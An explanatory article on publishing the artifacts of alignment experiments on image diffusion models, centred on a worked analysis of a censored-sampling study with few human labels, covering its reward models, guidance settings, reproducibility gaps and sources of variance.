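# Releasing code, labels and reward models from alignment experiments on image generators

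## Image generators, human feedback and the parts of a research release

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Developers train generators on large collections of images, but the output often differs from what people want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common failures as miscounted objects, distorted limbs, unattractive composition, and harmful or sexual content. In this field, alignment means changing a generator's output to better match what people want. Most methods start with people judging generated images, and their recorded judgements are called labels. Large projects collect more than a hundred thousand labels, while small-feedback experiments use roughly ten to a thousand.

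An alignment experiment on an image generator produces code, labels, images and trained networks as well as a paper, and the researchers must decide how much of this to publish. Other teams need the material to check the result. Some of it may also be useful to people with harmful aims, and nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in alignment research are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe a pair of opposite processes, one that gradually turns images into noise and one that turns noise back into images. The first needs no learning. A program takes a training image, X₀, and mixes in random noise, ε:

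Xₜ = √αₜ · X₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the step number t grows. At αₜ = 0.81 the mixture holds 0.9 parts image to 0.44 parts noise, and a viewer can still recognise the subject. At αₜ = 0.01 it holds 0.1 parts image to 0.995 parts noise and looks like static. The network receives the mixture, the step number and any prompt, and training adjusts it until it predicts the noise well.

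Generation reverses this process, starting from a full frame of random noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the frame, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and passes the slightly cleaner frame back to the network. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise each time. Generating an image takes from tens of steps to a thousand, with the broad layout forming before the fine detail. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed representation of the image and decode it into pixels at the end.

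A formula generates the random noise from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same noise. This noise shapes the whole picture, so the choice of seed matters a good deal. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) compared 1,024 seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.0 by FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. The best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. Two seeds picked at random will usually score closer together than these extremes, but the ranking largely held on a second set of 10,000 prompts, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 14 of 16 images right with one seed and only 3 with another. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, also report that changing only the seed makes a large difference to composition,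 visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

A published seed helps a second team obtain the same pictures but does not guarantee them. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the company's widely used diffusion software, explains that CPUs and GPUs use different random-number generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for the machine-learning library on which that software runs, does not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms.

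Few alignment researchers train a large generator from scratch. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, put the cost at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their own method started with generators that could already produce good images and added only minutes of labelling. An experiment's base model is the pre-trained generator it starts from. The exact version matters because Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 are different networks under one name, and labels that identify the flaws of one may be of little use for identifying the flaws of another.

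### How labels become a reward model

Raters cannot look at every image a generator makes, so researchers train a second network, often a much smaller one, to predict the raters' judgements. This network, called the reward model, takes an image, or an image with its prompt, and gives it a score.

The simplest label has two values. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, a rater clicked on every image that showed an unwanted feature. Those images are malign, with label Y = 0, and the rest are benign, with Y = 1. The reward model's output r lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that an image is benign. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

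loss = −Y · ln r − (1 − Y) · ln(1 − r)

Suppose the reward model gives an image a score of r = 0.9. If the rater marked the image benign, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the rater marked it malign, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and training lowers the score sharply. Yoon and colleagues multiply the loss for benign images by a weight below 1, which is 0.1 in several of their tests. With that weight, a benign image mistakenly scored 0.1 has a loss of only 0.23, while a malign image mistakenly scored 0.9 still has a loss of 2.30, so the trained reward model errs towards rejecting images. The labels don't include the weight, so a second team has to find it in the paper or the code.

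The other common label is a choice. A rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one. Many such choices, kept together with the prompts and images, form a preference dataset; Pick-a-Pic, which the users of a web application filled, is a well-known one. Researchers turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If images A and B have scores a and b, then

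P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person in fact made. A diagram by Xu and colleagues shows four pictures of an ocean with the scores 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. Between 0.6 and −1.4 the gap is 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring picture is 0.88. If the person did prefer it, the loss is 0.13; if the person chose the other, it is 2.13. Between 0.6 and 0.3 the predicted chance is 0.57, not far from a coin toss.

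Lai and colleagues point out that the formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a pairwise score of 0.6 means nothing by itself, whereas a binary score of 0.6 represents a probability. The gaps also depend on how a dataset records disagreement. If seven raters in ten prefer A and the dataset keeps the fraction 0.7, the loss on that pair is smallest at a gap of 0.85. If the dataset keeps only the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Releasing only the winners therefore loses information that individual votes would preserve.

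### Filtering, guidance and fine-tuning

Researchers can use a reward model at three points. Filtering, the least invasive use, leaves the generator unchanged. The reward model scores the finished images, and a program discards those below a threshold or keeps the best of a batch. Xu and colleagues, for instance, show the best of 64 images. This wastes the other 63, and a filter can't supply a good image if the generator hasn't made one.

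Guidance acts during sampling. At each step a program computes the gradient of the score, that is, the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the score fastest, and corrects the noise estimate to suit. The generator's weights stay as they were. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues the corrected estimate is

ε̂ = ε_base − ω · √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ ln r

where ε_base is the base model's own estimate and ω, the guidance weight, sets the strength. The aim is to draw each image x with a probability proportional to p(x) · r(x)^ω, where p(x) is its probability under the base model. Take two images that the base model produces equally often, one with r = 0.9 and one with r = 0.1. At ω = 1 guidance should make the better image nine times as frequent as the other, and at ω = 2 eighty-one times.

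Real samplers only approximate this. Classifier gradients can also shift the distribution of images in unintended ways, according to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026). Early in sampling, the image is mostly noise, so a reward model trained only on clean images guides it poorly. Researchers therefore either train the reward model on noisy images as well or apply it to a running estimate of the clean image. Anyone who downloads a reward model needs to know whether it was trained on noisy images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method that uses the score to adjust the starting noise and, like guidance, leaves the generator unchanged.

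Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the usual objective:

maximise (average score) − β · KL(new model ‖ base model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of images has moved from the base model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Lai and colleagues derive the ideal solution, which multiplies each image's probability under the base model by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one image scores a point higher than another, its frequency relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. When β is that low, the images become less varied, and the generator may exploit errors in the reward model by producing images that score well but that people dislike.

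Substituting ln r for the score and 1/ω for β gives the distribution that guidance is designed to sample from. In the ideal case, the two methods would produce the same images, and the practical difference is what researchers have at the end. Fine-tuning produces a new generator that runs without the reward model, whereas guidance produces a reward model and a sampling program, which cannot generate images without the base model. Direct preference optimisation, a variant of fine-tuning, trains the generator directly on the pairwise choices, so there is no separate reward model to release.

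### The parts of a release

The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an "artifact" as any digital object that researchers create for a study or that the experiment generates. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that a release consists of several such artifacts, each with its own terms about who may have it and for what purpose. An alignment experiment on an image generator can have nine artifacts.

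| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Paper | Explains the method, states the claims and gives the settings its authors thought worth reporting |
| Training code | Turns labels into a reward model; often includes the programs for filtering, guidance or fine-tuning |
| Labels | Record what the raters decided |
| Labelled images | Show what the raters were judging; without them the labels are a column of numbers |
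| Rater instructions | Define the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so that new raters can draw it in the same place |
| Reward-model weights | Let others score images at once, with no labels and no training |
| Base-model version | Identifies the generator whose output the experiment changed |
| Evaluation images | Show the output on which the reported result rests |
| Evaluation labels | Let others recount the result |

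Rater instructions can define what an experiment is about. Yoon and colleagues set out to remove "broken" pictures of bedrooms, and their written criteria count a misshapen bed as broken but garbled text as acceptable, which few new raters would guess. Evaluation labels are easy to overlook because they play no part in training, but they can make up most of the human work in an experiment that trains on little feedback. Yoon and colleagues trained their reward models on tens of labels and needed thousands to measure the outcome.

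Publishing one part of a release does not make up for withholding another. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can repeat a model's training from start to finish using the weights without the data and the code. They treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence.

### Reproduction, replication and marginal risk

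The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction, which obtains a result again from the original data and code, from replication, which tests the same claim afresh. For an image generator, replication means using new labels, new raters or newly written code. A team that runs the published program on the published labels and finds the same share of malign images has reproduced the result. If the original rater made unusual judgments, the reproduction will still depend on them, and only a replication with other raters would expose the problem. Older computing papers may use the two terms the other way round, as ACM did until it swapped them in 2020, a change it announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*.

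Research is dual-use when the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Yoon and colleagues concede that someone could "flip" alignment research to make a generator behave worse, but argue that their method gives the base model no new abilities. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to large models with downloadable weights, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They found in 2024 that existing studies seldom measured marginal risk.

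The same comparison applies to smaller files, but the baseline depends on the file. If a reward model works only alongside a public generator, the baseline includes everything people can already do with that generator. The baseline for a folder of explicit images includes similar images already in circulation.

A team preparing a release thus has to judge how much each part would help other people reproduce or replicate the result, and how much it would add to the risk. A useful part may or may not be risky. Rater instructions may decide whether a replication succeeds but be of almost no use to someone who wants to cause harm. The labelled images may be indispensable to a reproduction and also be the most hazardous files in the release.

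## A worked case: removing unwanted images with three minutes of labels

Yoon and colleagues presented their experiment at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. For comparison, they cited two earlier projects that had fine-tuned diffusion models, one with 1,000 new images and the other with 27,000 human annotations. They argued that a generator that already makes some good images doesn't need such training, because it is enough to prevent the bad ones, a task they called censoring. The most complex generator they worked on, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is now old, but the experiment is still a useful example because it is small and its appendices record most of the settings.

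### The target distribution and the sampler

The aim was to sample from the distribution that guidance targets at ω = 1:

p_censor(x) ∝ p_data(x) · r(x)

where p_data is the base model's own distribution and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose r is 0.9 for every benign image and 0.1 for every malign one. A generator that starts with 11.9% malign images, as in the simplest of the five tasks, would end with 1.5%, but one that starts with 68.6%, as in the task with the worst starting point, would end with 19.5%. Yoon and colleagues used a different labelling procedure for the case where most images are malign.

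For two tasks they trained the reward model on noisy images. For the other three they trained it on clean images only and applied it to an estimate of the finished picture:

X̂₀ = (Xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε_base) / √αₜ

ε̂ = ε_base − ω · √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ ln r(X̂₀)

The first line solves the noise-mixing equation for the clean image, using the network's noise estimate in place of the true noise. The second is the usual guidance correction, computed on the resulting estimate of the clean image. Yoon and colleagues concede that this version has no mathematical guarantee.

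Two further techniques, adapted from earlier work called universal guidance, strengthen the effect. In backward guidance, the program changes its estimate of the finished picture in several small steps, each of which raises the picture's score, and then works out what noise estimate would have led to the changed picture. In recurrence, the program takes a sampling step, adds the noise back and takes the step again. Yoon and colleagues ran each step four times, which makes sampling take roughly four times as long. All their best results depend on one or both techniques, so another team that implemented only the guidance equation would get noticeably worse results.

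### Five reward models multiplied together

In four of the tasks most images were benign, and malign examples were scarce. Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models for each of these tasks. All five saw the same malign images, but each drew its own equally large random sample from the benign ones. The final score was the product

r = r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · r₄ · r₅

An image that all five models score at 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.59, the product of the five scores. If one model scores it at 0.1 instead, the combined score falls to 0.066, a ninth of what it was.

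In the church task, the aim was to remove watermarks. A single model trained on 30 malign and 30 benign images left 3.02% of the output malign. A single model trained on all the data, including about 150 benign images, did slightly worse, at 3.84%. The ensemble reduced the share to 1.36%, and recurrence reduced it further to 0.76%. For handwritten sevens, however, the model trained on all the data did better than the one trained on a balanced sample, at 0.98% compared with 1.30%.

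Multiplying the scores also changes the strength of guidance. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the ensemble's gradient is the sum of five gradients, and when the five models agree, their combined effect on the image is five times as strong as one model's. This is presumably why Yoon and colleagues multiplied the guidance weight by five whenever they tested a single model, using ω = 10 instead of 2 for churches and bedrooms, for example, and 20 instead of 4 for Stable Diffusion. Someone who downloaded one of the five models and kept the ensemble's guidance weight would get about a fifth of the intended correction, and might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

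### Repeated rounds of labelling

The remaining task was to generate images of tench, a freshwater fish that is one of the classes in the photograph collection ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's tench pictures show people holding up their catch, so a generator trained on them produces faces as well as fish. On this task, 68.6% of the base model's images were malign.

Yoon and colleagues labelled these images in three rounds. In the first, they labelled ordinary output and trained a reward model on 10 malign and 10 benign images. They then generated new images under guidance from that model, labelled 10 more of each kind, and retrained on all the labelled images. A third round brought the total to 60 images. The share of malign images fell to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2%, and backward guidance with recurrence reduced it to 1.0%.

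The later rounds supply labels on the mistakes that the current reward model still lets through. To test whether this mattered, Yoon and colleagues trained other reward models on the same number of images, all from the unguided generator. With 40 images, the malign share was 10.7%, compared with 7.5% after two rounds. With 60 images, it was 6.8%, compared with 2.2% after three rounds. Labels from the later rounds therefore lowered the malign share more than the same number of labels on unguided images.

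Rounds are a poor fit for the other tasks because once guidance has reduced the malign share to 1%, a rater must look through about 1,000 images to find 10 malign ones. Conversely, Yoon and colleagues found an ensemble ineffective on a mostly malign task.

Labelling in rounds makes the experiment harder to rerun than labelling a single batch would, because the images in each round after the first depend on the reward model from the previous round. A second team that started with its own labels would soon be labelling different images. To reproduce the original training exactly, it would need the labelled images from every round.

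### The five results

The other base models were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the church and bedroom photographs in the LSUN collection. Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A photo of a human" and sometimes produced images with prominent lettering or only text.

| Task | Labels for training | Labelling time | Malign before | Malign after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens with a crossbar (MNIST) | About 100, of which 10 malign | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
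| Watermarks on churches (LSUN) | 30 malign; total not stated | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Faces in tench pictures (ImageNet) | 30 malign and 30 benign used | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms (LSUN) | About 900, of which 100 malign | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray text (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | About 600, of which 100 malign | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

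Three of the five tasks took the three minutes given in the paper's title. The other two took longer, but the rater still got through one image a second for the bedrooms and two a second for Stable Diffusion, because they had to click only on malign images.

A rater also had to look at more images than were used in training. At a malign share of 11.4%, finding 30 watermarked churches means looking through about 260 pictures. For the tench, the shares after each round imply that a rater would have needed about 220 random samples to find the 60 used in training. That still takes only a few minutes, but a team that plans to label only 60 images will not find enough malign ones.

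Checking the results took far more labelling. Each percentage in the last column is an average over five trials, with 500 images per trial for four of the tasks and 1,000 for the tench, so each required 2,500 or 5,000 judgements. Each weaker version of the method used for comparison needed as many again. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance, and their reported labelling times exclude evaluation. A second team with the original reward models could skip the three minutes of labelling, but it would still have to label the images for evaluation, which is most of the human work.

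These percentages measure only the share of images that were acceptable. Yoon and colleagues call this precision and distinguish it from recall, the variety of the images. A sampler that produced the same flawless bedroom every time would have perfect precision but be useless. They did not measure recall, which is hard to do, but printed unselected images for readers to inspect. Their evidence therefore supports the low shares of malign images better than it supports the claim that guidance preserves variety.

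Filtering is a natural comparison because it needs the same labels and no change to the sampler. For the tench, filtering with the first-round reward model discarded more than 70% of the output and left 32.0% or 29.8% of images malign, depending on the threshold. Guidance by the same model left 17.8%. For the bedrooms, filtering at the stricter threshold left 2.30% malign, compared with 4.56% for guidance by the ensemble alone and 1.36% with backward guidance and recurrence added. The filter averaged the five scores instead of multiplying them. Four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.2 average 0.8 and just pass the stricter threshold, although their product is only 0.16. A filter based on the product might have done better, while discarding more than the 44% of images this one rejected.

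### Where the few labels got their power

The reward models for churches, bedrooms and Stable Diffusion started from ResNet18, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yoon and colleagues replaced its last layer and trained the whole network on their own labels.

They also tried the bedroom task with a network that had random starting weights. It fitted the training images but correctly classified only 71% of new malign images and 43% of new benign ones. Guidance by this network left 15.7% of bedrooms malign, compared with 12.6% without guidance. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the harder tasks require pre-training. The test only partly supports this, because the failed network also had a different architecture and worked on noisy images. The lack of pre-training is still the most likely explanation for the failure, so the 900 bedroom labels depended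 on a much larger set of labels that other people had made years before.

Another test shows that the labelled malign images need not come from the generator. Yoon and colleagues replaced the 30 watermarked churches with 30 screenshots from the website of Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. The malign share fell to 1.4%, compared with 0.76% for the original method. The two runs also used different guidance weights, so the gap does not precisely measure the effect of the substitution. A second team without the original labelled images could still expect to build a working reward model from similar ones, though it would be replicating the result rather than reproducing it.

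### What counted as malign

Yoon and colleagues did all the labelling themselves. They justify this by calling their criteria concrete and minimally ambiguous, which is fair for crossed sevens or human faces. They report no measure of agreement between raters. The people who chose the criteria also judged whether the method had worked, so anyone who wants to judge the images independently has only the written definitions as a guide.

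The most detailed definition is for the bedrooms. An image is broken if it meets any of seven criteria:

- the layout of the room is unclear;
- the bed is not a well-defined rectangle;
- a human or dog has a distorted face;
- the lines of walls or ceilings bend;
- the picture falls into disconnected fragments;
- an object is unrecognisable;
- the image is so bright or dark that it hides the shapes of things.

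Three kinds of oddity are acceptable: complicated patterns on bedding or wallpaper, violations of physics such as impossible reflections, and garbled text. The appendix gives examples for both lists, but raters still have to decide how crooked a line must be to count as malign. With 12.6% of images rated malign at the start, a slightly stricter rater could change both that figure and the final one.

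The definition of a watermark in the church task is narrower than the task's name suggests. An image counts only if it shows Shutterstock's logo in the centre or its web address at the bottom. The white crossing lines in the same watermark do not count by themselves, because raters often could not make them out. Other companies' watermarks do not count either, because they were rare. The figure of 0.76% is therefore the share of churches with a recognisable Shutterstock logo or address. A new rater who marked every watermark would find more, so the two figures would not be comparable. Similarly, in the tench task, a face is malign but a hand or an arm is not.

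The Stable Diffusion task has the loosest definition of an unwanted image. Yoon and colleagues describe the fault as prominent embedded text, or text with no visible person, but their appendix doesn't list criteria for it as it does for bedrooms. An annotator could label an image with lettering on a T-shirt or a distant shop sign either way. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), which also trains a reward model on human labels, reserves yes-or-no labels for content with clear annotation guidelines and allows rankings for other cases. By that standard, the Stable Diffusion task needed either better guidelines or a different kind of label.

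### Settings that a rerun needs

Some of the numerical settings are easy to miss. The loss weight, which reduces the penalty for rejecting benign images, is 0.1 for four of the tasks but 0.02 for the crossed sevens. Yoon and colleagues lowered it further for the single models trained on all the data, which had about five times as many benign images as the balanced models. They divided it by five for bedrooms and Stable Diffusion, but by four for the sevens and by ten for the churches. Readers couldn't work out these values from a simple rule, so the paper or the code has to include them.

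The paper is inconsistent about data augmentation, in which a program makes altered copies of each training image. A general appendix on reward models describes making 10 to 20 copies per image by rotation, flipping, cropping and changes of colour, but the appendices on churches, bedrooms and Stable Diffusion all describe training "without data augmentation". Of the other two sets, the crossed sevens received only rotations and the tench images received the full range of alterations. A programmer who followed the general description would therefore train three of the five sets of reward models differently from the original. The specific appendices are probably right, since they also give the exact number of images and training steps, but only the original code could confirm this.

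| What a rerun needs | Where the paper gives it |
|---|---|
| Definition of a broken bedroom | Appendix K, with examples |
| Definition of a watermark | Appendix I |
| Definition of stray text | A short description in the main text |
| Loss weight and training steps | Appendices H to L, separately for each task |
| Guidance weight | The same appendices; five times higher for single models |
| Data augmentation | Appendix F, contradicted for three tasks by Appendices I, K and L |
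| Base model | Links to public models for four tasks; training settings for the sevens |
| Starting weights of ResNet18 | The default of a software library, with no version number |
| Evaluation images | Appendices H to L; the fullest set is for bedrooms |
| Seeds | Not given |

The sevens task is the simplest in the paper, but it is among the harder ones to reproduce exactly from the text because Yoon and colleagues trained its base model themselves, on 5,000 handwritten digits. The other four tasks start from generators that anyone could download. A second team without the weights for the sevens model would have to train its own, which would probably not produce crossed sevens exactly 11.9% of the time. Replicating the task would still take few resources.

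A smaller problem is that a library's default weights for ResNet18 can change between releases, so a team that installs the current version may start from different weights without noticing. Recording the version number would prevent this.

### What the authors released

The paper's abstract links to a public GitHub repository and promises code there. The paper does not promise labels, labelled images or trained reward models, and does not mention a licence for any of them. A team planning a rerun should therefore check the repository for each item before deciding whether it can reproduce the experiment or only replicate it. The team should also check the licence, because it may not permit reuse of files that are free to download.

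The paper's appendix prints 1,000 guided bedroom images, 500 with backward guidance and recurrence and 500 without, and outlines the malign ones in red. Readers can check the judgements behind the percentages by applying the seven criteria to these images and comparing their verdicts with the paper's. The check covers only a fifth of the images behind each of the two bedroom results, and the printed pictures are too small to show some faults that would be visible in the original files.

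The Stable Diffusion images needed more care. The prompt asked only for a photo of a human, but some results showed undressed bodies, and Yoon and colleagues blacked out parts of them before printing. Their statement that the data contained nothing harmful or sensitive covers ImageNet, LSUN and MNIST but not Stable Diffusion. Anyone releasing the labelled images for this task would have to deal with nudity, even though the labels concern only text. Releasing labelled images of churches or handwritten digits would not raise this problem. The hazard depends on what the generator produces, which can't be reliably judged from the subject of the labels.

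### Later work on the method

Other researchers took up the idea of changing a generator with little feedback. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) cites the experiment. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also aims to reduce the amount of human feedback needed, but it fine-tunes Stable Diffusion instead of leaving its weights unchanged.

The most direct follow-up, *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025), applied the method to TopoDiff, a diffusion model that draws the shapes of load-bearing parts. TopoDiff already used automatic checks during sampling, but some of its designs did not reach their supports, and others contained material disconnected from the structure. Human experts could see these faults at a glance and labelled more than 20 designs in under two minutes. A few dozen labels for each fault were enough to train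 a small reward model.

Kim and colleagues then posed 100 design problems and generated three designs for each with every version of the system. The share of designs with faulty supports fell from 48.3% to 31.3% after the first round of labelling, and to 28.7% after a second round that used designs guided by the first reward model. The share with floating material, which was lower to begin with, rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round and dropped to 4.67% after the second. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all types of failure, which overlooks that rise.

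The method therefore carried over to a new subject, with new labels and a different base model, but the gain was much smaller. The share of designs with faulty supports fell by about two-fifths, whereas Yoon and colleagues had removed between 89% and 99% of malign images in their five tasks. Kim and colleagues used a shallow network as their reward model and averaged the scores from the two rounds instead of multiplying them, either of which could have reduced the gain. Judging whether a structure meets its supports may also be harder than spotting a watermark. Their experiment shows that the approach can help elsewhere, but it does not replicate any of the original five results, because it used different generators and different definitions of a malign image.

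## Why small-feedback results vary from one run to the next

Two teams that run the same alignment experiment will usually get different results, even if neither makes a mistake. The result depends partly on which images were labelled, who labelled them and which random numbers the programs used. With only tens of labels, any of these can matter. A team therefore needs to know how large a difference to expect before it decides that a replication has failed.

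### The parts of the variance

If the chance elements of an experiment are independent, the variance of the final malign share (the square of its standard deviation) is roughly a sum of six parts:

V_total = V_images + V_rater + V_init + V_noise + V_eval + V_judge

| Part | What varies | Do repeated seeds capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| V_images | Which images the rater saw during training | No, unless each run has a newly labelled batch |
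| V_rater | Who labelled those images, and how strictly | No |
| V_init | The reward model's starting weights and the order of its training data | Yes, if each run trains a new reward model |
| V_noise | The starting noise of the generated images | Yes |
| V_eval | The prompts and the number of images in the final test | Partly: the images change but the prompts stay the same |
| V_judge | Who decided whether the final images were acceptable | No |

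With one prompt or none, V_noise and V_eval become a single term, because the seeds alone determine which images are in the test. When a team labels in rounds, the sampling seeds also affect training, because they help determine which images the rater sees next.

The variances of different sources add up to the total variance. If one source has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and another has 1, the combined standard deviation is about 3.2, so removing the smaller source hardly helps. Real experiments also have interactions between sources, which this sum leaves out. For example, a judge who is strict about crooked walls will mark down every model that generates bedrooms, but especially one trained on feedback from a rater who let crooked walls pass.

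Repeating a run reduces only the parts that the team draws again. For an average over k runs,

V_average = V_shared + V_redrawn / k

If five runs use the same labels and the same judge, V_images, V_rater and V_judge are all part of V_shared, and adding more runs would not reduce them. The results could agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

Repeating a run with different seeds often doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of training examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a study of language models, the three seeds changed the order of the training data, the initial weights of the trained layers and the random sampling, but not the training examples. The models' agreement scores, which run from 0 to 1, typically had a standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Changing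 the examples too could have increased this variation.

The ensembles of Yoon and colleagues have a similar limit. Using a separate sample of benign images for each model averages out some of the luck in choosing those images. But all five models share the same 30 watermarked church images, so if those were unrepresentative, every model would learn from the same unrepresentative set.

### What an interval around 0.76% covers

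The malign share of 0.76% in the church task is an average over five trials of 500 images, which comes to 19 malign images in 2,500. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in such a count:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.0076 and n = 2,500, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. With 3 malign images in 500, its lower limit is below zero.

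Suppose a second team reruns the published programs, generates 500 images and finds 4 malign ones. Its share is 0.8%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 2.0%. That fits the original result but would also fit a true share twice as high.

Both intervals show only how much the share would change if the same system made more images and the same judge assessed them by the same standard. They do not account for a new batch of labels, a new rater or mistakes by the judge. Those mistakes matter more when malign images are rare. If a judge wrongly marks one benign image in 200 as malign and never misses a malign one, an observed share of 0.76% corresponds to a true share of 0.26%. The same error rate would barely change the starting figure of 11.4%.

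Yoon and colleagues don't specify what they changed between the five trials, so it is unclear whether the trials cover more than this. They may have used one ensemble throughout and changed only the sampling seeds, or trained new reward models for each trial. When comparing averages, they refer to "single" and "union" models in the plural, which hints at retraining but doesn't confirm it. They probably didn't collect new labels for each trial, because the labelling times they report are for one set.

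Their failed bedroom experiment is more informative. The reward model without pre-training left 15.68% of images malign, with a standard deviation of 5.25 points over five trials. That is 392 of 2,500 images, so each trial must have had 500. If only the sampling seeds had changed, the standard deviation should have been about √(0.1568 × 0.8432 / 500), or 1.6 points. A standard deviation of 5.25 points would very rarely arise from sampling alone, so something else must have varied, most likely the reward model itself. Readers can apply the same test to the chart of the church results. With 500 images per trial and a rate of 0.76%, the standard deviation should be about 0.4 points, and a much wider error bar would suggest that the trials differed in more than their seeds.

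The bedroom figures also show that a fixed number of judgements gives a more precise average when spread over more trials. After subtracting the variance that comes from judging a limited number of images, the standard deviation between trials is about 5 points. With five trials of 500 images, the standard error of the average is 2.3 points. Using ten times as many images per trial would reduce it only to 2.2, while running ten trials of 250 images, with the same total number of judgements, would reduce it to 1.7.

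### How small a difference an experiment can detect

Large effects can be detected with few images. In 500 church images from the unguided generator, a judge should find about 57 with watermarks, compared with about 4 under the best version of the method. Sampling noise could not plausibly hide that difference.

Comparing two good versions is much harder. Adding recurrence to the church ensemble reduced the malign share from 1.36% (34 of 2,500 images) to 0.76% (19 of 2,500). A standard test that accounts only for random variation in image sampling gives a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If those were the true rates, a repeat with the same number of images would have only a 54% chance of finding a significant difference. With 500 images per version, the chance would be about 15%. A team would need around 4,600 images per version to reach the customary 80% chance.

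A second team that finds no significant benefit from recurrence in 500 images has therefore learned very little. These calculations are also optimistic, because they leave out the variance from retraining, new labels and new judges.

### Training the same reward model again

Most measurements of how reward models vary between training runs come from language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training a reward model with five seeds. Its overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011, but its score on a category called Ties, which tests subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072. When the seed stayed the same over five runs, the variation on Ties fell to 0.008, so the seed, rather than unpredictable hardware, caused most of the difference. An overall score can hide this instability, which matters for censoring because censoring depends on how the reward model treats borderline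 images.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preference data gave quite different scores to the same responses. The variance of the scores averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of over 2. Some of this variance may be harmless, because Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so the researchers also examined how much the gap between the accepted and the rejected response varied.

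These results don't transfer directly to small image classifiers. Pre-training probably makes Yoon and colleagues' reward models more stable, because a ResNet18 starts each run with the same weights except in its new last layer. But training each model on only 60 to 200 images probably makes them less stable. None of these experiments measured what happens when a team collects a new set of labels, so the effect of V_images on small-feedback experiments is still largely unknown.

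### How far raters disagree

Raters can agree often by chance, especially when most images are benign, so researchers correct for it:

agreement = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is how often raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are measures of this type, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

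Suppose two raters each mark 10% of images as malign and agree on 91% of all images. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. That would usually count as moderate agreement, but the raters would share only 55% of their malign labels. If one rater picked out 30 malign images for training, the other would accept 16 or 17 of them. Such disagreements help determine what the reward model learns from a set of 60 labels, whereas many of them average out in a dataset of 100,000.

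The wording of the question has a large effect on how much raters agree. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot test in which online workers rated 100 real and 100 generated images on five-point scales. With ordinary labels for the options, agreement (alpha) was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for match with the text. More specific questions and labels raised these figures to 0.39 and 0.26.

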